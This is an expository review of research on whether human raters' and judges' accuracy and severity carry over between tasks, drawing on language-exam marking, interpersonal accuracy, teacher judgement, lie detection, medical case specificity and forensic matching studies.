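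There is also some evidence that spotting errors and rating performance draw on different abilities. The mechanics took cognitive and personality tests, and the traits associated with accurate observation mostly differed from those found in earlier research on performance ratings and on judging people. This is a reason to be cautious about using an error-detection test to choose people who will rate overall quality.

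### Raters in language examinations

Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed a German test for foreign students who want to enter a German university. Two raters marked each performance. All the raters were trained and experienced teachers or specialists, but their severity still differed by up to 4.26 logits in writing and 2.85 in speaking.

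To see how large 4.26 logits is, take an essay that a rater of average severity would be equally likely to give either of two neighbouring marks. The harshest of the 29 writing raters would choose the higher mark about 10% of the time, and the most lenient about 89% of the time.

The speaking section is the better test of transfer because it had nine scored tasks and 31 raters. In 15.4% of the 279 combinations of rater and task, the rater's marks differed significantly from those predicted by their overall severity. Chance would account for about 5%. Some raters were therefore noticeably harsher on particular tasks, even though all nine were meant to measure the same ability.

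These interactions were real but seem to have been much smaller than the general differences in severity. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits for the raters' general severity. If each task supplied roughly a ninth of the evidence about a rater, the standard deviation of task-specific severity was about 0.35 logits. Raters' severity on one task would then correlate at about 0.84 with their severity on another, once noise was removed. This rough estimate suggests that severity carried over well between these tasks.

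That figure probably overstates how well severity would carry over to a different examination. Each rater heard the same examinee do several of the tasks and scored them using the same guidance and related scales. A rater who was in a harsh mood that day would have been harsh on all nine tasks, which would make severity look more stable than it is.

The writing section had only one task, in two linked parts, so it can't show how severity varies between tasks. But raters marked overall impression, treatment of the task and language separately, and in 37.9% of the combinations of rater and criterion, the rater's severity on that criterion was inconsistent with their overall severity. Eckes considers this less worrying than it looks, because the criteria measure different aspects of writing.

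One reason severity might change between tasks is that tasks weight criteria differently. Suppose a rater is one mark too harsh on grammar and one mark too lenient on content. In an examination that gives both equal weight, the two errors cancel out and the rater seems average. In a test that counts only grammar, the same rater, marking the same way, will be one mark too harsh.

Zribi and Smaoui (2021) compared two kinds of essay in *Rater-task interaction effects on testing EFL learners' written performances*. Thirty students of English at a Tunisian university each wrote a narrative and an argumentative essay, and 50 university teachers marked all 60 essays on five criteria. Half of the teachers had more than ten years of marking experience, and the other half had one to three.

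| Range of severity, in logits | Narrative essays | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced teachers | 4.92 | 3.85 |
| Novice teachers | 3.99 | 3.61 |

Both groups disagreed more about narratives, and the gap was larger for the experienced teachers. Most of the experienced teachers also gave the narratives lower marks. However, a range depends only on the harshest and most lenient raters, and it doesn't show whether the same teachers were harshest on both kinds of essay. There were also no correct marks to compare with, so the lower marks could mean that the teachers were harsher on narratives or that the students wrote worse ones.

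Experience may sometimes help raters stay consistent across tasks. Zribi and Smaoui cite a 1999 study by Weigle in which inexperienced, untrained raters were harsher on essays about a graph than on essays about a general topic, while experienced raters were consistent. But in Zribi and Smaoui's own study, experienced teachers disagreed with each other more than novices did, so experience alone doesn't seem to give raters a shared standard.

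### When the marking scheme settles most answers

Severity and accuracy both carried over well in a study with much simpler answers. In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020), nine trained raters and one expert marked 200 examinees' answers to 15 questions in the listening section of the same German test. The examinees heard a recording and wrote a word or a short phrase, and the raters marked each answer right or wrong using a list of correct answers.

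The harshest and most lenient raters differed in severity by only 0.28 logits. The raters agreed with the expert on 92.8% of the answers overall, and each rater's agreement was between 92% and 95%. Severity differed significantly in only four of 150 combinations of rater and question, and accuracy in only three of 135. Both counts are lower than would be expected from chance alone.

The lack of flags probably means that the true question-specific differences in severity were small. A lack of flags can also result from a test too weak to detect anything, as it may have in the study of the 20 essay raters, but this study had many more combinations. If the differences had typically been as large as their standard errors, about 0.17 logits, around 25 of the 150 combinations would have been significant.

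In the one clear exception, one rater accepted 47% of the answers to a question and another accepted 73%, although their overall severity was nearly the same. Raters also found this question the hardest to mark accurately. Neither of the two was unusually inaccurate given that difficulty, so a check on accuracy alone would have missed the difference in severity. Presumably the first rejected too many good answers and the second accepted too many bad ones.

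Raters probably differ less in severity on listening answers because the list leaves them less to decide. This fits Hoyt and Kerns's meta-analysis of 79 studies, which Eckes cites in the 2005 paper. On average, raters' severity and their reactions to particular people accounted for 37% of the variance in ratings. The share was 49% for qualities that raters had to infer, such as overall achievement or personality traits.

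Even so, the listening study covers transfer only between questions of the same type in the same test. It doesn't show whether a rater who does well with a list of acceptable phrases would also do well at judging the quality of an argument.

### From one examination to the next

Severity can also change over time, even when the type of task stays the same. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) uses one measure of severity and two of consistency to study a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national English examination between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency weren't stable, and they were hard, though not impossible, to predict from one year's examination to the next.

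The group was more predictable than its individual raters. Its characteristics became more stable when the same raters came back, but became unstable again when newcomers replaced many of them. This may be because raters who work together develop a shared standard, and some of what looks like a personal trait belongs to the group.

Studies disagree on how much marking varies between teams of raters. Palermo cites a study of English school examinations in which the team a rater trained with accounted for 8–16% of the variation in accuracy. Another study found small team effects or none, depending on the method of analysis, and Palermo's own data on American tests showed relatively little variation between teams.

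The instability over the years does not necessarily contradict a 1998 study, which Eckes cites as evidence that differences in severity persisted in groups of raters for three years. A group can contain harsh and lenient raters every year without the same people being harsh each time, so a researcher has to follow individual raters to predict how each will mark.

In Palermo's data, individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day, even though the raters as a group didn't become more or less accurate over the scoring period. A rater's good result on known-answer cases one day is therefore an imperfect guide to their accuracy the next day, even on the same questions.

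### Does passing on one prompt qualify a rater for others?

People may treat a rater who has done well on one prompt as qualified for all of them, because testing every rater on every prompt is expensive and a good result must reflect some general qualities, such as care and a willingness to follow the marking scheme.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that raters stay equally severe and accurate from one task to another. In Borman's study, a rater's accuracy on one job only moderately predicted accuracy on the other, and severity didn't carry over. In the Georgia data, even changing the papers within one writing test could change which raters looked most accurate. It is safest to assume that raters will stay consistent when the questions are similar and have a detailed list of acceptable answers, as in the listening test, but much of that consistency comes from a good marking scheme.

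Obvious signs of general ability, such as experience and education, seem to be a poor way for employers to predict how accurately raters will score. Palermo found that raters' results on qualifying tests predicted their later accuracy, while their experience and education did not. The raters had qualified for the items they went on to score, so this doesn't show that a qualification carries over to other kinds of work.

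In the testing programme that Palermo studied, raters trained on a separate marking scheme for each research-skills item. For short writing items, they trained on a scheme that covered one purpose, such as narrative or argument, and one range of school grades. Raters usually qualified for several similar items. This compromise seems sensible given the evidence, although it relies on someone's judgement of which items are similar.

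Testing organisations can reasonably reply that raters don't need to be interchangeable, or equally good at everything, if training, monitoring and statistical adjustment can limit the resulting errors in scores.

Training can reduce differences in severity between raters but doesn't remove them, as the 4.26-logit range among trained TestDaF raters shows. After that study, the organisers focused training more on making each rater self-consistent than on making all raters equally severe. The linguist Tim McNamara had recommended this in 1996, arguing that a statistical model can correct for stable differences in severity.

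Giving raters benchmark texts to compare against may also help. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* tested this approach on primary-school pupils' writing across different topics and genres. The results agreed with those of other rating methods, and less of the variation in scores came from the raters or the particular task. Raters can use the benchmarks as a fixed standard on an unfamiliar topic, but someone first has to choose suitable texts and decide how good they are.

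Monitoring deals with instability more directly because it provides new evidence about raters while they are marking. The programme in Palermo's study mixed in answers that experts had already scored, and also had two raters independently score 15% of the responses. Supervisors used both sets of results to decide whose work to recheck. This approach doesn't rely on accuracy carrying over from an old task, but experts have to score some answers from the new one.

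Adjusting scores statistically for rater severity can make a large difference to individual candidates. Eckes describes two candidates whose essays received average scores of 4.33 and 4.50, on a scale where the highest level began at 4.50. The first was rated by the harshest rater in the group and another who was somewhat harsh, and the second by two very lenient raters. After adjustment, the scores became 4.65 and 4.03, so the candidates swapped levels. Across the whole test, adjustment would have changed the level of 13.5% of candidates in writing and 17.1% in speaking. TestDaF later adopted adjusted scores as its official results.

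However, adjusting for a rater's overall severity can't correct for extra severity on one task. In the listening study, the rater who accepted only 47% of the answers to one question had an overall severity of 0.12 logits but a severity of 0.90 on that question. Subtracting 0.12 would have left most of the severity on that question uncorrected.

Adjustment can also miss errors that the whole group shares. In the listening study, seven of the nine regular raters were significantly harsher than the expert. An analysis without the expert would have used the raters' own average as the standard, so it would not have shown that the group was harsh.

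These methods need some overlap between raters to work on a new task. In the German test, two raters marked each performance, and because the pairs varied, the model could compare raters who had never marked the same candidate. It could also estimate severity from the current examination, without assuming that last year's figures still applied. If only one person marks the new task, the model can't separate the rater's harshness from the candidates' weakness.

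## Is being a good judge of people one skill or many?

Borman's students judged job performance, which is only one of the things people judge about each other. Psychologists use the term interpersonal accuracy for how well people make all such judgements, including whether someone is angry, outgoing or lying. Nearly everyone has practised these judgements since childhood, and researchers have built well over a hundred tests of them with known answers, so a general ability to judge accurately ought to show up here if one exists.

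### An average correlation of 0.19

Schlegel, Boone and Hall (2017), in *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy*, gathered 622 correlations between pairs of tests, covering 135 tests and 103 samples with 13,683 people. Each correlation comes from people who took two tests, such as one on recognising emotions and one on spotting lies. The overall correlation was 0.19. Correlations were generally higher when the two tests covered similar domains or used similar methods, and Schlegel and colleagues concluded that individual differences cluster within domains.

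A correlation of 0.19 is too low to help much in picking a judge. If scores are roughly normally distributed, someone in the top half on one test has about a 56% chance of being in the top half on another. Ranking people with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 17 assorted tests by the Spearman–Brown formula, compared with about five jobs in Borman's study.

Noise in the tests partly explains why the correlation is only 0.19. If each test had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for noise would raise the correlation to 0.32, and with reliabilities of 0.4 it would be 0.48. But for all the tests to measure one skill, their typical reliability would have to be about 0.19, and many are clearly more reliable than that. In *Comparing static and dynamic emotion recognition tests*, for example, two of the tests correlated at 0.45, which, sampling error aside, is possible only if their reliabilities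 average at least 0.45. So noise probably makes a general skill look weaker than it is, but it can't explain most of the gap between 0.19 and 1.

The average also mixes pairs of nearly identical tests with pairs that have little in common. Someone who wants to know whether a good judge of emotions will also be a good judge of honesty needs the figure for that pair, which could be well above or below 0.19.

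### How a shared format can look like a shared skill

Suppose two tests, one on reading emotions and one on reading personality, both show short silent videos and ask people to choose one of four answers. People who concentrate well on brief clips or are good at ruling out wrong answers will tend to do well on both, so the scores will correlate even if the two abilities are unrelated.

The same problem arises within a domain, because tests of the same thing often use similar formats. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs pairs of tests that share a domain but not a format, and pairs that share a format but not a domain. These correlations are invented:

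| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Different domain | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Half of the rise in correlation from 0.10 to 0.40 comes from the format. Without the other two cells, a researcher might attribute the whole 0.30 to sharing a domain.

The case for a single skill looks strongest in emotion recognition. *Seeing emotions in the eyes* reports strong correlations between four emotion tasks and treats them as largely measuring the same skill. *Emotion Recognition from Realistic Dynamic Emotional Expressions Cohere with Established Emotion Recognition* found that individual differences were consistent across three tests, one with posed expressions, one with enacted ones and one with people telling real emotional stories. That result is harder to attribute to a shared test format because the material differed so much, although people in all three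 tests still had to recognise emotions from a recording or a picture.

Skill at one kind of judgment seems to carry over only weakly to a similar one. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, tested 101 people, some of them therapists or other helping professionals. The participants took an emotion recognition test, then watched or listened to four people describing a bad experience. At set points they guessed what the speaker was thinking and feeling. Emotion recognition helped predict only one of the scores for these guesses, the one for unspoken feelings in audio-only recordings, and the evidence for that link was weak. The scores were probably noisy because there were only four speakers, so the true link may be stronger than it looks.

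### Telling people apart and knowing what people are like

In personality research, the same ratings can produce quite different accuracy scores, depending on which kind of accuracy is measured. The two main kinds are trait accuracy and profile accuracy. Trait accuracy is how well a judge compares people on one trait, such as when judging which of three strangers is the most outgoing. Profile accuracy is how well a judge compares traits within one person, such as when judging whether a stranger is more agreeable than outgoing.

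In this invented example, two judges give three strangers scores out of 10 for how agreeable, extraverted and moody they are. Each cell lists the numbers in that order.

| | Correct ratings | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 5, 2 | 8, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 8, 4, 4 | 8, 5, 3 | 3, 4, 8 |
| Cleo | 7, 6, 3 | 8, 5, 3 | 2, 6, 7 |

Judge P gives everyone the same ratings, which happen to be the group's average, so P's profile for each person correlates with the correct one at 0.95 on average. But P can't tell Ana from Cleo and has no trait accuracy. Judge Q puts the three strangers in the right order on every trait, which is perfect trait accuracy. But Q thinks people are far moodier and less agreeable than they are, so Q's profiles correlate with the correct ones at about −0.82.

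P's success comes from knowing what a typical person is like, which is close to what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy. To exclude this knowledge, researchers also calculate distinctive profile accuracy, which measures how well a judge sees where someone differs from the typical person. P would get no credit on this measure.

Hall, Back and colleagues (2018), in *How do different ways of measuring individual differences in zero-acquaintance personality judgment*, combined five studies in which people judged strangers on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Accuracies for the separate traits correlated very weakly with each other, so someone who was good at spotting extraverts was hardly more likely than anyone else to be good at spotting conscientious people. Trait accuracy was also only weakly related to overall profile accuracy.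 When Hall and colleagues combined all five traits, trait accuracy correlated substantially with distinctive profile accuracy, but the two scores came from the same ratings, and the links between trait and profile accuracy became negligible once they removed that overlap.

The weak correlations between traits are partly what we would expect from short tests. Similarly, in *Comparing static and dynamic emotion recognition tests*, total scores on the three tests correlate at 0.31 to 0.45, but scores for single emotions, such as anger, correlate across tests at only about 0.125 on average. A single-emotion score is noisier than the total because it uses only some of the items, and a score for a single trait judged in a few strangers is noisy for a similar reason.

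Studies do seem more likely to find a link between judging personality accurately and recognizing emotions when they use more strangers. In *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*, 121 people judged 30 strangers on eight traits, from photographs and from 30-second clips with or without sound. Trait accuracy and distinctive profile accuracy both correlated positively with scores on a standard test of emotion recognition. Most earlier studies of this link had used far fewer strangers and found weak or inconsistent results.

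The known answers are also somewhat doubtful, because in much of this research they come from the strangers' own questionnaires. A judge who correctly sees that someone is less agreeable than they claim gets a lower score for it.

### Teachers judging their own pupils

Teachers are a better guide to professional evaluators than people who watch a stranger for 30 seconds, because teachers have known their pupils for months and a test can show how much the pupils know.

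Kolovou, Naumann and colleagues (2021), in *Content-specificity of teachers' judgment accuracy regarding students' academic achievement*, studied 54 mathematics teachers and 55 German teachers in the Swiss canton of Zurich. Their pupils, aged about 13, took separate tests in three areas of each subject. After seeing some of the questions, the teachers rated how each pupil had done in each area compared with others in the canton. Accuracy was how closely a teacher's ratings followed the differences in test performance within the class. It was fairly low, with average coefficients of 0.25 to 0.33, which can be read much like correlations. An earlier meta-analysis had found an average of 0.63.

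Kolovou and colleagues estimated how strongly accuracy in one area correlated with accuracy in another, using a model that accounts for short tests and small classes.

| Subject | Areas compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Geometry and data/functions | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Geometry and arithmetic/algebra | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Data/functions and arithmetic/algebra | 0.59 |
| German | Listening and reading | 0.63 |
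| German | Listening and language knowledge | 0.58 |
| German | Reading and language knowledge | 0.57 |

They interpret these as distinct abilities that overlap a good deal. This seems right for German, where a model with separate abilities fitted much better than one with a single ability. In mathematics, the advantage was only slightly larger than its standard error, so a single ability remains possible. The correlations are also uncertain, as their 95% intervals together span 0.34 to 0.84. Without the controls for teacher training and for teaching several classes, the estimates rise to between 0.69 and 0.82.

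Yet even 0.6 may exaggerate how far a teacher's skill carries over. Within a class, pupils' performance in one area correlated with their performance in the others at 0.87 or more, and teachers' ratings of the same pupil correlated at 0.79 to 0.88 across areas. A teacher could therefore form one general impression of each pupil, use it for all three areas and be about equally accurate in each, without any knowledge specific to one area. Kolovou and colleagues raise this possibility. Each teacher also judged their own class, and if some classes are easier to judge than others, that would make accuracy look consistent across areas too.

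Only twelve of these teachers taught both subjects, so the study can't show whether accuracy carries over from mathematics to German. In the BiKS project, a long-running German study of children's schooling, primary-school teachers' accuracy in judging arithmetic correlated at only 0.07 to 0.18 with their accuracy in judging vocabulary or reading. Kolovou and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 between vocabulary and reading.

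All these correlations need correcting for noise, which can be done roughly with the project's own data. Karing, Rausch and Artelt (2024), in *Teacher Judgement Accuracy*, report that teachers' accuracy in each area correlated with their accuracy in the same area about six months later, at around 0.4 for mathematics and 0.5 for vocabulary and reading. If these are used as reliabilities, the corrected correlation between vocabulary and reading is about 0.84, while arithmetic's correlation with either is between 0.15 and 0.40. On these figures, judging vocabulary and judging reading are nearly the same skill, while judging arithmetic is mostly a different one. Similarly, in a 2011 study of how well teachers judged pupils' confidence in their own abilities, accuracy for reading correlated with accuracy for writing, but neither correlated significantly with accuracy for mathematics.

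Karing and colleagues conclude that judgement accuracy is fairly stable over time within a domain but is not a general ability. Their weakest argument is that teachers judge pupils' achievement much better than they judge test anxiety or interest in a subject. Average accuracy can differ in this way even if the teachers who judge achievement best are also the best judges of anxiety and interest.

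Karing and colleagues studied 64 German teachers who predicted whether each of seven pupils would get each of seven reading questions right. About two-thirds of the predictions were correct, but the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged only 0.20. The researchers measured how well each teacher ranked the pupils, estimated the class's overall level, and estimated how widely the pupils' scores would vary. These three components of accuracy correlated with each other at between −0.06 and 0.31. Spinath had found similarly low correlations in 2005 when teachers gave general ratings of their pupils. Scores based on seven pupils and seven questions are noisy, but the results also fit Cronbach's argument that ranking people correctly and estimating their average correctly are different abilities. A teacher who is good at choosing which pupils need extra help may therefore be poor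 at predicting how many pupils will pass.

The most likely reason accuracy doesn't carry over between subjects is that judging someone's work takes knowledge of the subject. In one experiment, trainee biology teachers learned about a single topic, such as the importance of plants in ecosystems. They became better at judging pupils' ideas about that topic, but not about others, such as decomposition.

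### Do people differ at all in detecting lies?

Researchers disagree about whether some people are better than others at detecting lies, and so about whether there is any individual skill to carry over. People correctly distinguish true statements from false ones only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, some studies by the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues found groups who did better, including secret service agents, but critics have called those results a statistical fluke.

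Luck can make people look like experts. Suppose 1,000 people each judge 20 statements, and all of them have a true accuracy of 54%. About 15 of them would get at least 16 right, a score of 80% or better. If a researcher retested only those 15 with new statements, their average would fall back to about 54%.

Bond and DePaulo examined this question in a 2008 meta-analysis that covered 247 samples, 12,704 judges, and 6,060 people who told lies or truths. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, they looked for three signs of real differences in ability.

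The first was consistency from one set of statements to another. The estimated reliability was 0.13, so by the Spearman–Brown formula a typical test would have to be about 27 times as long to reach 0.8.

Judges differed less in their ability to detect lies than in their readiness to believe what they heard. Their ability also varied less than how believable speakers were and how easy speakers' lies were to detect.

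In the last check, people who were good at recognising lies were not also good at recognising the truth. A judge who was merely suspicious, like the mechanic who was more inclined to fail a step, would do well only with the lies.

The meta-analysis drew published replies from Maureen O'Sullivan, who had worked with Ekman, and from Terri Pigott and Meng-Jia Wu, who raised problems with combining standard deviations from different studies. A more general objection is that low reliability can mean either that people have the same ability or that the test gives them no chance to use it. If liars and truth-tellers in a set of videos behave identically, even an excellent judge will do no better than chance.

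Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, consider two explanations for poor lie detection. One is that people rely on the wrong signs. For example, they strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) and less with avoiding eye contact (0.15), although many say they look for eye contact. The other is that there are few reliable signs to find. If that is the main problem, lie detection tests are a poor way to find out whether some people are more perceptive than others.

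The second explanation also attributes more of the outcome to the liar. *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability* takes this view and notes that researchers have seldom studied who lies well, or even described in detail the lies used in their studies. Someone who seems good at spotting lies may just have met a run of bad liars.

Bond and DePaulo's results are good evidence against using scores on the usual tests to choose human lie detectors. They are much weaker evidence against a general skill at judging people, because lie detection may be the task that gives judges the fewest useful cues.

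### Is there such a thing as a good judge?

Some researchers doubt that the "good judge" of personality exists, or think that people differ too little in this ability for it to matter. Someone can look like a good judge without having insight into other people, through luck, an easy set of people to judge, or a habit of giving everyone typical ratings. Cautious predictions had the same effect in Cronbach's example of the eight interviewers.

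General intelligence seems to explain little of the overlap between tests. In a meta-analysis of 38 samples, Murphy (2011) found that intelligence correlated at 0.19 with accuracy in reading other people. If it correlates at 0.19 with each of two tests, it would by itself produce a correlation of only 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04, between them. Schlegel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 between tests, so most of that must come from something else. Part of it may come from basic sensory ability. Schlegel (2019) reports that people who are better at telling similar sensations apart, such as tones of slightly different pitch, tend to be better at recognising emotions.

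The evidence fits a weak general ability alongside stronger abilities in particular areas. The general ability is probably stronger than the raw correlation of 0.19 suggests, because many of the tests are short and therefore noisy. But even with better tests, it wouldn't prove strong enough to replace testing people on the kind of judgement they will have to make. The clearest evidence comes from the teachers. After correction for noise, their accuracy in judging vocabulary and reading was closely related, but their accuracy in judging arithmetic was much less closely related to either.

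Researchers still don't know how far each area extends. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* lists the consistency of good judges across domains as an open question. The project it describes tries to answer this with an app in which each person makes hundreds of concrete judgements about others, on a wide range of subjects. This should make short tests much less of a problem, and make it easier to see which kinds of judgement the same people tend to be good at.

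## Does expertise in one field improve judgement in another?

Teachers' skill at judging pupils seemed to depend on knowledge of the subject. Psychologists who study experts have long argued that expertise in general depends on knowledge of the field, and that most of an expert's advantage disappears outside it.

In a classic chess study, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner a board for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the position from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. With pieces on random squares, all three placed only a few, and the master did no better than the others. Later work pooling many such experiments found a small advantage for strong players on random boards, but most of the master's apparent memory skill was familiarity with patterns from real games.

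Other kinds of expertise can be just as narrow. *Jack of all trades, master of one* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which experts on modern cars were better than novices at telling modern cars apart, but no better with antique ones. Orthodontists judge the symmetry of faces better than other people, but not the symmetry of other things.

### Why a good diagnosis says little about the next one

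Medical diagnosis is a little closer to checking someone's work than remembering a chessboard is, because a physician has to weigh evidence and reach a verdict that may be right or wrong. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched physicians work through simulated cases, and in 1978 they published a book on how physicians reason. The physicians formed a few hypotheses early on, then gathered information to test them. Novices used the same method, and experts differed mainly in thinking of better hypotheses sooner.

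A physician's accuracy on one case also poorly predicted their accuracy on the next. Studies typically found correlations between cases of 0.1 to 0.3, a pattern now known as case specificity. These correlations are about as weak as those between different tests of judging people, and at 0.2 it would take 16 cases to rank physicians dependably. Medical schools have largely replaced exams on one long case with exams on many short ones. Geoffrey Norman (2005) reviewed more than 30 years of this research in *Research in clinical reasoning* and found little evidence that clinical reasoning is a general skill.

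If physicians do better on some cases than others because they know more about some diseases, they should do about equally well on two cases that require the same knowledge. *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving* (Norman, Tugwell and colleagues, 1985) tested this by giving trainees simulated patients whose problems overlapped to different degrees. Some trainees saw the same case twice, played by a different actor each time. Whether they diagnosed it correctly the first time barely predicted whether they would the second time (kappa = 0.12).

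Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone is right, as it was for the dogs' eyes. Even so, a gap in knowledge can't explain why someone diagnoses a disease correctly in one patient and misses it in another. The difference may have come partly from small details, such as how each actor described the pain, or much of it may have been luck.

### How much of case specificity is measurement error?

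Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, looked for the source of the inconsistency in three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions on each. If performance depends on the case, as the term "case specificity" suggests, a student should do consistently well or badly on all the questions about one patient.

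A student who answered one question about a patient correctly could easily get the next one wrong. The interaction between students and individual questions had an average variance of 0.111, compared with 0.020 for the interaction between students and cases. About 80% of the measurement error came from questions within cases.

This moves the inconsistency from cases to questions but doesn't explain it. A student who missed a question may have a lasting gap in their knowledge, or may just have guessed badly. Each student answered each question only once, so these data can't separate the two (the problem with one session per task described earlier). Kreiter and Bergus similarly warned in 2007 that some of what researchers call case specificity may be an effect of the day of testing.

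Another set of results shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a "task". A group of 247 trainee general practitioners in Belgium answered 159 short clinical questions in 2005 and 2006. The questions covered 50 topics in four fields: the chest, urogenital system, locomotor system and skin. The published variances imply the following correlations.

| Scores compared | Implied correlation |
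|---|---|
| Two single questions from different fields | About 0.04 |
| Two topics from different fields, with unlimited questions on each | About 0.3 |
| Two whole fields, with unlimited topics and questions in each | About 0.8 |

The same trainees therefore look extremely inconsistent, moderately consistent or very consistent, depending on the size of the unit. Asking more questions on one topic removes only the noise. Averaging over many topics also evens out each trainee's strengths and weaknesses, because a trainee who knows little about one skin disease may know a lot about another.

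The 0.8 is a rough estimate because there were only four fields. It may also be too high, because the trainees took the test in one morning, so someone who had slept badly would have done worse in every field. But it suggests that a physician's average accuracy over many chest problems could be a good guide to their average accuracy over many skin problems, even though their result on one chest problem is almost no guide to their result on one skin problem.

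For the same reason, a test needs many topics. In the Belgian data, 120 questions would have ranked trainees with a reliability of 0.77 if spread over 60 topics, but only 0.66 if spread over eight.

Statistical models of other clinical examinations also suggest a mixture of general and specific abilities. Mattick and colleagues estimated in 2008 that transferable skills accounted for 13–16% of the variance in one examination and content-specific factors for 43–54%. Some ability therefore seems to be general, but performance on any one case depends more on content-specific factors.

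Some of the inconsistency may come from the raters rather than the physicians. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analysed ratings of medical students treating real patients. The occasion, which included the particular patient, accounted for less than 18% of the variance, and the score depended mainly on which supervisor gave it. If a different person marks each case, differences between the markers can look like differences in a student's skill from case to case.

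### Matching faces, fingerprints and cartridge cases

Forensic matching is a cleaner test than medicine, where cases differ in so many ways that it's hard to say what stays the same between them. A forensic examiner decides whether two faces, two fingerprints or two spent cartridge cases come from the same source. The question is always the same and only the material changes, much as it does for an evaluator who applies one marking scheme to several subjects. Researchers also know where each image came from, so they can make as many cases with known answers as they like.

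In *Match me if you can*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) gave four of these tasks to two groups of 124 people with no forensic training. Three used faces, fingerprints and cartridge cases. The fourth used artificial prints, which the researchers made by carving a pattern into potato halves and stamping them in ink, so nobody could have practised with them. Each task had between 40 and 98 pairs, and the researchers measured accuracy as d′, the same measure of discrimination as for the jet-engine mechanics.

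People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others. All six correlations were positive and statistically significant in both groups. The figures below are calculated from the component loadings that Growns and colleagues published, so they may be off by about 0.02. The last column shows the two groups' average, corrected for noise.

| Tasks | First group | Second group | Corrected average |
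|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and artificial prints | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Firearms and artificial prints | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Faces and artificial prints | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Fingerprints and firearms | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Faces and fingerprints | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Faces and firearms | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The average uncorrected correlation between such tasks is about 0.34, well above the 0.19 for tests of how accurately people judge each other. About 8 tasks would be enough to rank people with a reliability of 0.8. But 0.34 is modest for tasks that use exactly the same question. Someone in the top half on one would have about a 61% chance of being in the top half on another.

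Growns and colleagues also report that a single component accounted for 42% of the variance in the first group and 35% in the second. The component is real, but most of the variance lies outside it. The first analysis covered five measures, including a questionnaire on motivation, and the second covered six. Even if the measures were unrelated, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance in the first analysis and 17% in the second.

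Whatever these tasks share seems fairly specific to matching. Scores had no clear relationship with people's motivation. In the second group, they also had little relationship with how quickly people found an object in a crowded picture or how well they learned which shapes appeared most often.

Faces were the exception, correlating with the other three tasks at an average of 0.27 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. These low correlations can't be mostly noise, because *The Oxford Face Matching Test* reports that when 71 people took a standard face-matching test twice, their scores correlated at 0.77. In the same study, scores on a face-matching test and a face-memory test correlated at about 0.4. For faces, using the same material therefore seems to matter at least as much as asking for the same kind of decision. One reason may be that people look at faces all their lives, so experience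 has had more time to create differences in skill that don't carry over to other materials.

Later work supports both the general ability and the exception for faces. In *Domain-general individual differences in visual comparison*, Growns, Gough and Helm (2024) ran three more experiments and added footwear marks and toolmarks. They found that the ability extended across all five tasks and that people's scores were stable on retesting. *The novel object-matching test (NOM Test)* describes a standard test that uses unfamiliar objects and measures general object-matching skill better than face-matching skill.

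### Examiners outside their own discipline

All of those people were novices. The general ability could matter less after professional training, because examiners learn so much about one kind of material. To test this, Growns and colleagues gave matching tasks to 93 novices and 85 working examiners with 1 to 47 years of experience. Of the examiners, 13 specialised in faces, 42 in fingerprints and 30 in firearms. Everyone did a task in each of these three fields and one with novel objects.

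The table shows each group's average d′, followed by the share of verdicts that someone with that d′ and no bias towards "same" or "different" would get right.

| Material | Novices | Examiners from other disciplines | Examiners in this discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 (80%) | 1.91 (83%) | 2.19 (86%) |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 (58%) | 1.60 (79%) | 2.91 (93%) |
| Firearms | 2.31 (88%) | 3.16 (94%) | 3.39 (95%) |
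| Novel objects | 1.41 (76%) | 2.29 (87%) | (none) |

Examiners did best in their own discipline but also beat novices on the other tasks. Specialists beat novices by 0.84 standard deviations on faces, 4.13 on fingerprints and 1.27 on firearms. Examiners from other disciplines beat novices by 0.42, 1.78 and 1.05, which is about half of the specialists' advantage for faces and fingerprints and about four-fifths for firearms. On the novel objects, which no examiner had special knowledge of, examiners beat novices by 1.34 standard deviations.

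This is better evidence for transfer than anything from chess or medicine, but it doesn't show that an examiner's accuracy stays the same on new material. A typical firearms examiner would be right about 95% of the time with cartridge cases but only about 75% with fingerprints. A fingerprint examiner who moved to cartridge cases would lose little accuracy, mainly because the cartridge task was easy enough for novices to get 88%.

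The average for outsiders also combines disciplines that performed differently. On fingerprints, the face examiners had a d′ of 2.20 and the firearms examiners 1.34. This difference may not mean much, since there were only 13 face examiners.

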